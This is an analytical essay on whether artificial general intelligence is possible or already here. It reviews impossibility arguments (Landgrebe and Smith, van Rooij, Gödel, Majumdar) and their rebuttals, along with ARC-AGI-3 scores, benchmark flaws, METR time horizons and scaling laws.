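William Rapaport, a computer scientist who has long worked at the same university as Smith, reviewed the book's first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). He separates two claims that the book conflates: that no known mathematics can adequately model complex systems, and that no mathematics ever could. The book supports the first with many examples and then asserts the second. It grants that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but says that a sufficient one would take a bigger revolution than the invention of calculus, and it cites Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled that out. Rapaport replies that two great physicists' opinions are not a proof, and that people before Newton could have said the same about physics.

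Step 3 of the argument, that low training error guarantees nothing about new kinds of situation, is true. But a system without that guarantee may still succeed, depending on what it has learned. Suppose two programs are trained on sums of numbers below 1,000. One stores the answers and the other learns to add columns and carry. Both make no errors in training, which guarantees nothing about larger numbers, but only the second will add those correctly.

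Another weak point is the assumption that AGI requires a copy of the brain. According to Rapaport, the book says the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how something works inside, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Most AI researchers want simulation. He borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which someone flying a hot-air balloon doesn't need to know what every atom of gas is doing and would only be distracted by that information. People's abilities also vary, so there is no single brain to copy, and a machine only has to fall within the human range.

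In their recent paper, Landgrebe and Smith defend the need for a complete model by pointing out that even partial damage or intoxication can impair a brain. This shows only that a brain needs its own parts. Other intelligent systems may not need the same ones, just as aircraft can fly without flapping their wings even though a bird with a broken wing can't fly.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains cope with a non-ergodic world, and this is the hardest fact for their argument. They say the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and this is what they mean by intelligence. (The claim about preparation is doubtful, since people spend a long childhood learning.) So a physical system can deal with an unpredictable world without having a mathematical model that predicts it. They would reply that a computer, unlike a brain, can only carry out models, but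 a program can respond well to the world without being a model that predicts it.

The book warns that the errors of any approximate model of a complex system grow exponentially. That is a serious problem when forecasting an hour of traffic from a single photograph. But a driver keeps watching the road and corrects small errors before they grow, and a machine with a camera can do the same.

People also act on incomplete knowledge and often get things wrong. Rapaport objects that the book's standard for self-driving cars is the reliability of a mathematical proof, when human drivers have accidents. The book's examples of how inadequate models fail include missing a pun and answering a cry for help with a routine question, but people sometimes do both. The book also lists steam engines and computers among the things that nobody can model completely, yet engineers build them.

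Landgrebe and Smith argue that flawed tests, and tests whose answers had leaked into the training data, have exaggerated what language models can do. They concede that this doesn't prove AGI impossible. Their claim covers all machines, now and in the future, so showing that a particular test was flawed can't establish it. They also predict that if researchers tested models on constantly renewed material that developers couldn't prepare for, the models would be unable to cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training.

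Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because almost any long message is a new sequence and chatbots answer such messages all the time. If it means new kinds of problem, the prediction is reasonable, and scores on unfamiliar tasks can test it. Success would count against the argument, but failure would not rule out AGI arriving later by another method.

### A search that would take too long

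In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking may be a kind of computation, so that a program with human abilities could exist, but they offer a proof that finding it by machine learning would take far too long. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and she can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will.

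Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some maximum length, that chooses a human-like behaviour in a new situation with a probability of at least

|B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and |B| is how many there are.
- B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s.
- n is the length in bits of the description of a situation.
- ε(n) is a small margin above chance. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than a fixed power of n, such as 1/n².

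Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them. A random choice is right 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the program must beat chance by 1/n², it has to be right only 1.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a tractable method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that there isn't one, but nobody has proved it. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. If the size n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

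The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a 0 or a 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program can predict the 0 or 1 perfectly, or no program that short can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different.

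Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the strings as "situations" and the 0s and 1s as "behaviours", run it several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, she would conclude that the first case was true, and otherwise that the second was. This would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so her method can't exist.

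Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it properly. They think the same applies to individual abilities such as language and perception.

### Whose behaviour is it?

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. Dr Ingenia's problem is initially about human behaviour, but in the proof her method receives the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which needn't resemble anything people do. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and useless on those examples, so its failure on them wouldn't prove that it fails to learn human behaviour.

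One could avoid the gap by defining the problem to require the method to learn from any examples a computer can generate quickly. The formal version allows this, and the theorem then holds. But it becomes a theorem about learning arbitrary patterns, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are easy to compute but too hard to learn. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples of its output don't help predict the next one.

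Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also rule out tasks that computers can already do. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition, every step of the proof stays the same. Yet neural networks learned to label those photographs well. The proof would also apply to the trivial task of telling bright pictures from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ImageNet is much narrower than human perception, and Guerzhoy agrees that computers haven't solved image recognition in general. But the proof doesn't use any property that makes human behaviour harder than ImageNet.

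He also points out that a particular learner has built-in biases, which every learner needs. Networks designed for images, for example, have a structure that suits natural pictures. To show that AGI is intractable, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that no bias makes it learnable.

One might repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the outputs of hash functions and secret codes. Guerzhoy replies that if the examples a machine learns from include the person's written working, learning may become much easier. If they leave out the secret key to a code, the task is impossible but also unnatural. A person who saw only the coded messages couldn't learn to predict them either, so failing at this wouldn't make a machine less capable than a person.

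Language models also suggest that human behaviour is much easier to learn from than the examples in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems necessarily fall short even of Dr Ingenia's very low standard. But when people write, they choose each word in a situation, which is the text so far, and language models predict those choices enormously better than chance. A model guessing at random among 100,000 tokens would be right once in 100,000 times. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about what happens as situations get longer without limit.

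The theorem is also about acting like people, but AGI only has to match what people can do. For instance, experts wouldn't have made some of AlphaGo's best moves.

Van Rooij and colleagues also use their theorem to argue against companies that present AGI as inevitable. They are right that nobody has shown that it is, and Guerzhoy agrees. He doesn't claim that AGI is feasible, and he accepts that we may never find the right biases for it.

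### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known mathematical argument against thinking machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in 1989.

Lucas's argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any system of axioms and rules that a computer could check, provided that the system covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about numbers that is true exactly if the system can't prove it. If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G, and the system would be inconsistent. So a consistent system can't prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, so the mathematician's mind can't be that system. He applied the same reasoning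 to every such system and concluded that the mind isn't a machine.

The standard rebuttal is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. To show that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent. This may be possible for a simple system, but if a mathematician's mind were such a system, nobody could write down its axioms, let alone check them. Experts make mistakes even about systems they designed. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that the axioms on which Frege had based arithmetic led to a contradiction.

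People aren't consistent, so a machine that matched them wouldn't have to be either. Turing pointed out in 1947 that theorems like Gödel's don't limit the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes. It is also unclear whom the machine has to match. Rapaport quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who asks which machine, which outputs and which human the argument is about. A real mathematician proves a limited number of theorems in a lifetime, and nothing in Gödel's work prevents a machine from proving them too.

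### Could anyone certify an AGI?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar presents a theorem about recognising AGI that resembles Turing's and Gödel's limits. Under the paper's definition, an AGI must meet nine requirements, which include succeeding at most tasks, learning new ones quickly, combining skills, using tools and accurately judging its own reliability. All nine are relative to a specified mix of tasks and a budget of time, memory and computing power. Majumdar argues that no program could examine any given system's code and always determine correctly whether the system meets this definition.

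The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to almost any question about what programs do. Suppose someone had a perfect certifier and one program that was an AGI. They could take any other program P and write a program Q that runs P first and then behaves like the AGI. Q is an AGI if P stops, and does nothing useful if P runs forever. They could then find out whether P stops by running the certifier on Q, but Turing proved that no program can do this for every P.

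The paper's own definition creates a difficulty for this proof because it gives every system a fixed budget. The certifier could run Q on a task until the budget ran out, and if there were finitely many tasks, it could in principle test Q on all of them. With infinitely many tasks, the question might still be undecidable, but Rice's theorem doesn't settle it directly, because the theorem is about programs without such limits.

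The theorem assumes that at least one system meets the definition, so even if it holds, it is no reason to think that AGI is impossible. If no system could meet the definition, a perfect certifier would be easy to write, because it could answer "no" every time.

The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from certifying a particular system. No program can tell, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly, but computer scientists have proved that many sorting programs do. Rapaport makes the same point about the halting problem, which doesn't stop us from knowing that many programs halt.

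*The Relativity of AGI* also contains a theorem about how fragile generality is. Suppose an AGI must succeed at 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds at every task in the usual mix but would fail at one outside it. If that task came to make up 6% of the mix, the system would succeed at only 94% and would no longer be an AGI. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but the proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 5% here. If the task made up 4% of the mix, the system would still be an AGI. A related theorem, which rules out robustness to every kind of disturbance, has a similar flaw, because its proof works only if the definition allows no failures.

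People are fragile in this sense too, because anyone would fall below 95% if enough of their work consisted of tasks they couldn't do. This fragility is a good reason to state which tasks a claim of AGI covers, but it isn't evidence that machines are less general than people.

Majumdar also finds that no finite number of tests can settle whether a system is an AGI for every possible mix of tasks, because it might fail at something the testers never tried. Driving tests have the same limit, and we still use them to license drivers. Majumdar concludes that a system can't improve itself by a method that requires it to certify each new version as an AGI. He accepts that it could still get better at the tasks it can observe, and it could do that by testing each new version against the last.

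## Have current systems already reached human-level generality?

No set of tests can prove that a machine would succeed at every possible task, but we don't ask people for such proof either. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence we use for each other, and concludes that today's large language models are already AGI.

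### The case that AGI is here

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They don't think it has an exact threshold, but they think some cases are clear, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. We can't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we go by what they say and how they solve problems. Daily Nous quotes their summary of this method: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates."

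Johnson describes three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the last:

- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and is competent at creative and practical reasoning.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

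Chen and colleagues think the best language models had reached the expert level by early 2026. They don't think the superhuman level is necessary, because hardly any people would reach it. Other researchers at their university found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human in conversation 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans.

They conclude that current models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. The word "individual" matters because no single person can do almost everything people can do. A tax lawyer usually can't write a fugue or prove a theorem in topology, and a language model can already do a much wider range of things than she can. But she could learn many of the things she can't do yet, which is a large part of why we call her intelligence general. So comparing a machine with an individual favors the machine if we count what it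 can already do, but may count against it if we consider what it can learn.

### Errors, goals and slow learning

Chen and colleagues also answer a list of objections, including the one about bodies. They say that hallucination, in which a model confidently states false things, is becoming rarer and that people have false memories too. Elisa Freschi, commenting on the philosophy blog, objects that models make kinds of mistakes no person would make. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge ends, while a language model's errors are unpredictable.

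This last objection is the most useful one, because a colleague who knows when to say "I don't know" is much easier to rely on. Testers can also measure this ability. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra on its knowledge test, down from 92% for the model it replaced. OpenAI's own test gave Astra a rate of 4.2%. The difference shows how much such figures depend on the questions, but Artificial Analysis's results suggest that the problem is shrinking, though still large.

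Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form goals of their own or act without a prompt. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it only answered questions. Will Conner replies that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals in new situations, and that the comparison gives no reason to think otherwise.

"Forming goals" can mean wanting something that nobody asked for, or setting intermediate goals while doing someone else's task, as when a programmer finds that a database is corrupt and decides to repair it first. A machine could do every human job without wanting anything for itself, but many jobs would require it to set intermediate goals.

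One objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. That's true of chess, where the rules stay the same, but in a job that keeps changing, the slower learner would always be behind and so perform worse. The answer also won't satisfy Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning.

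### Is behaviour enough?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the method itself. In a shop, he can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree. If he knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Likewise, he argues, the fact that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text is relevant evidence, and considering it isn't bias.

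This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person. Maudlin goes further and agrees with Block that no output could ever be enough to show intelligence, because it could come from a table of stored replies. Such a table would be larger than the universe, but Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good outputs without being that large. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. If outputs aren't enough, researchers can look inside the system. Gurnee and colleagues made an early attempt at this when they changed a model's answers by replacing hidden words inside it.

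Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for their behaviour, but we do have one for language models, since engineers built them to predict tokens. He accepts that AGI may be possible but wants evidence that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

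It's hard to see how any computer could pass a test that requires behavior its code, data and input can't explain, because everything a program does follows from those three things. People might fail the same test one day, if neuroscientists ever explain the brain completely. The phrase "it predicts tokens" describes what the training rewards, but it doesn't explain how a model gets from "the animal that spins webs" to eight legs. Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* commentary, says that researchers have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

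Salvaggio calls the argument circular. He says developers train models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so thoughtful-looking text can't be evidence of thought. This is a strong objection to the Turing test, but a weaker one for tasks whose results anyone can check. He accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. He doesn't say what would persuade him that a machine thinks, but success on tasks that developers had no chance to train for would avoid the circularity.

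Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro argue that models can match human answers by a different process. They compare the models to pigeons that researchers trained in the 1960s to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people in general. Marcus and his co-authors also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. The difference in process matters for AGI even if we judge only by behaviour, because it leads to different behaviour when evidence is scarce.

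Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, and slow adoption could also explain a small effect.

Marcus and his co-authors also accuse Chen and colleagues of relying on a weakened definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that others later redefined it as doing well on tests or doing paid work. Gubrud's definition shows that the history is more complicated. But Marcus and his co-authors do define AGI themselves, as a system that is robust across environments, copes reliably with new situations and pursues goals on its own. Tests can provide evidence on all three, which makes their objection the most useful of the objections.

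The blog post *Turing cycles* suggests that this question may not have a single answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a set of interrelated abilities, so machines may have it in one sense and lack it in another. If so, we can learn more from results on particular abilities than from a verdict on AGI.

### Games without instructions

The best-known test of coping with new situations is ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released in March 2026. The player gets a simple turn-based game with no instructions and has to work out what the moves do and what the goal is, then reach it. This tests the kind of goal-setting that jobs require. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

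At launch, the score for each level depended on how many moves the player needed:

score = (human's moves / AI's moves)², with a maximum of 1

The human in this formula is the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Because the score depends on efficiency as well as completion, an AI that solved every level but always needed 26% more moves than that person would score 1/1.26², or about 63%.

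| Model | Score in the standard setup |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Gemini had the best score at launch, although ARC Prize's revised figures from April gave Claude Opus 4.6 0.50%. When the record was 7.8%, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would master the test by the end of the year if the line on the chart continued. Astra's 3 September score came less than six months after the launch.

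ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra a second score, 99.9%. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

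OpenAI had complained about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores as 38.3% with the two settings and 7.8% without. (That would be almost a fivefold rise, not a threefold one, so the two figures may not be from the same set of games.)

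Chollet replied that a harness made for the benchmark is off limits, but that general-purpose settings available to every customer are fair. His distinction seems right. When researchers at Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-made harness, it scored 97.1% on a game the harness was made for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's settings were not made for a particular game. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other models, which played under the same conditions. The 99.9% figure is arguably fairer for comparing it with people, since the human players could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

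### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

By one measure, Astra did better than people, needing fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down each game's rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand to keep track of what was happening. Chen and colleagues say a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, and Astra seems to have had that ability for these games.

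In the spring, ARC Prize said that the test would warn people when AGI arrived, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. But when scores did rise rapidly, his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

This fits ARC Prize's definition of AGI, even though it may look like moving the goalposts. Under that definition, an AGI must be able to acquire *any* skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Like Chollet's grid puzzles, these games need only very basic knowledge. A system that can't learn them as fast as people do isn't AGI, but learning them that fast shows only that a system can learn one kind of thing. The result does undermine the claim that the test could show that AGI has arrived.

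The models may also already be familiar with games like these. ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official scores private, but the format is public, so developers can train models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private test called Witness, on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. We would expect these results if Opus 5 had been trained on many similar games, but they don't prove that it was.

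Astra raises the same question. It still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". It may work out new rules so easily that it needs little reasoning, or it may have had a lot of practice at this kind of game. Outside the games, its progress was uneven. TNW reports that Astra matched its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's overall index. It gained about 80 points in long knowledge work on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, which means it would win about 61% of comparisons with the older model. It lost about as much on a set of tasks weighted by economic value.

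OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, so work tasks matter more for its claim than the games do. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no Astra result on GDPval, the company's test of tasks from real occupations. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman's launch-day slogan, "Welcome to the AGI era", as a claim about how people will one day remember the moment, which no test could confirm now.

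### When the test is wrong

A bigger problem with familiar tests is that models may have seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software and runs tests on its solutions. Companies long used it to show how well their models could code. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

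These 82 make up 16.4% of the set. A perfect programmer could therefore score as little as 83.6%, and a model would need some luck, or to have memorized the expected solutions, to score much higher. Because leaked answers raise scores while faulty tests lower them, nobody can judge a model's ability from its score alone. In September, the research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

The faults can mislead people on both sides. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, forecast that the best model would score 85% by the end of August 2025. That month, a reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the best score was 75%. With so many faulty tests, a 10-point shortfall is weak evidence that progress was slower than the scenario predicted.

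### Half the time is not enough

METR tests models on tasks whose difficulty it measures by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's results for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%.

To estimate these horizons, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. It can be written like this:

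P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

- t is how long the task takes a human expert.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β (beta) says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5's two horizons give a β of about 0.81, and we can then work out how short a task has to be for greater reliability:

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
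| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last two rows are rough because they are extrapolated from the curve. People also fail more often at longer tasks. But few employers would keep a bookkeeper who got one job in five wrong. The 50% horizon, which gets most of the attention, doesn't measure how far a model falls short of the reliability employers expect.

Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. In January she guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain because METR has few tasks that long, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from 5.3 to 66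 hours.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. A test needs tasks that a program can mark, which favours tidy ones. From data on how OpenAI's staff use AI for real research, he finds that the length of task AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This is evidence against the forecasts, but not evidence that progress has stopped. He had little comparable data from Anthropic.

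### Work that needs judgement

In November 2026, METR extended its tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

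One likely reason is how developers train them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so it works best where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. Nobody can immediately check whether a new research direction is good.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

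Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. It is also unclear how many test designs by human newcomers METR's staff would have found useful. Still, both studies suggest that models are better at carrying out a plan than at judging whether it was worthwhile.

A model can be extremely useful without that judgement if people supply it. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express summarises METR's 11-week examination of AI research at Anthropic. The company had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But human researchers still controlled the work and used the models largely as assistants. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR also saw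 signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

### Learning on the job

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept only its own notes, and almost 100% when it also kept its earlier reasoning. Some of what looked like poor reasoning in these games was therefore forgetting, which engineers could largely fix. The scores also show that notes are an imperfect substitute for memory, because they contain only what the model wrote down.

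A game is also much shorter than a job. After three months, a new employee knows which clients pay late and which spreadsheet not to trust. A language model's parameters don't change while people use it, so it can keep what it learns at work only in notes, stored records or the text it is processing. GPT-5 scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of long-term memory storage. Success within a single game doesn't show that a newer model would remember what it learned last week.

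In the discussion on Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great difficulty forming new memories. He doesn't think such deficits stop a person from being generally intelligent. That is a reasonable use of "intelligent", and it supports Chen and colleagues. But AGI has to match what people can do, and someone with severe Korsakoff's syndrome can't do most jobs. This may be the clearest case in which a system could be intelligent in Chen and colleagues' sense and still not be AGI.

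### The sceptics' record

Chen and colleagues complain about sceptics who shift their position each time machines succeed, then predict failure just beyond what machines can do now. Some sceptics have done this, but others made predictions that have held up. The table includes some of the most specific claims, from people with quite different views.

| Claim | What has happened since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
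| LeCun, 2022: no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots were answering such questions correctly about a year later | Failed |
| Longmire: scores of about 1% on ARC-AGI-2 confirm that models can't handle really new tasks | Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026 | Failed on this test |
| A LessWrong user, August 2025: no model that year would have eight times GPT-5's time horizon | The longest 50% horizon at the start of 2026 was about twice GPT-5's | Held |
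| Marcus, October 2025: the benefits of scaling have begun to fade | Progress has continued, for disputed reasons | Unclear |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2026: models can't cope with new material that developers couldn't prepare for | Astra did well on hidden games, but in a public format | Doubtful |
| Marcus, 2022: AI will not manage three of five tasks by the end of 2029, one of which is to work as a competent cook in any kitchen | No robot can yet do this | Open |

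The claim about scaling is the hardest to judge. According to METR's report on Anthropic, the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by benchmark scores. If Marcus meant that progress was slowing, this counts heavily against him. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. So he could still be right that computing power alone brings smaller gains than it used to, if better methods have more than made up the difference.

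Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably say that developers can prepare for a test whose format is public. A fairer test would use a new kind of task each time. METR's open-ended tasks begin to do this, and the models did badly on them.

Longmire said in advance what would change his mind, so his position is easier to check than most. Astra has come close to passing the kind of novelty test he asked for, and it had to revise its picture of each game as it played. He also required that a system's answers become more varied when a task is strange, and Astra's scores don't show whether this happens.

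## Can present methods reach AGI, and what do researchers expect?

AI models have improved faster since late 2025, but METR doesn't think faster growth in training compute is the reason. So whether present methods can reach AGI depends partly on what counts as a present method. Bigger language models alone might never reach AGI, even if a language model with a few additions does.

### What developers scale

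At first, scaling meant training larger networks on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the loss is the average penalty for predicting the next token badly. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens should have a loss of 1.94. Multiplying N and D by ten takes about 100 times as much computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81, which raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct token from about 14% to 16%. An infinitely large model would reach only 18%, because text is partly unpredictable.

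The formula predicts only the loss, not what a model with that loss can do, so this return may be better than it looks. Most tokens are either easy to predict or a matter of taste, so a small average improvement could be a large one on the few tokens that decide whether a proof works. R&D World reports that Marcus, in an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society, compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the old trend in computer chips, which "ran out". He gave Meta's Llama 4 as an example of a model that fell short of the trend.

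Developers now also scale reinforcement learning. It depends on the earlier training, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and k is the number of attempts. If a model solves a kind of problem once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts give it a 0.1% chance of at least one success to learn from. If better pretraining raises its success rate to one in 1,000, that chance rises to 63%. This may be what Brockman meant when he said that improving the first stage of training makes all the later steps easier, because the model needs to make fewer mistakes to learn.

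The third thing to scale is the reasoning a model does before it answers. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could keep models improving even if Marcus is right about bigger models.

### What critics think is missing

In January 2026, Hassabis and LeCun told audiences at the World Economic Forum in Davos that today's language models were not enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that it might take one or two more breakthroughs. He wanted systems that learn from a few examples, keep learning, remember for longer, and reason and plan better. LeCun said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence and that the field needed a completely different approach.

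Hassabis and LeCun are making different claims. Hassabis, whose company makes the Gemini models, could be right if someone adds a better memory to Gemini. LeCun would then be wrong, unless the addition changed the system so much that nobody would still call it a language model.

The hardest of these gaps to close may be learning after training. Suppose a hospital adjusts a model's parameters to teach it new procedures. The training penalises only mistakes about the procedures, so it can also make the model worse at unrelated skills, such as French. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. They can prevent much of it by mixing old material into the new training, but that is slow and expensive for a system that has to learn something every day.

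World models, the approach LeCun prefers, have this problem too, like language models. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a robot that practises for millions of steps and then meets different lighting or an object that weighs less than expected. Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues added a way for world models to keep learning by adjusting while they plan.

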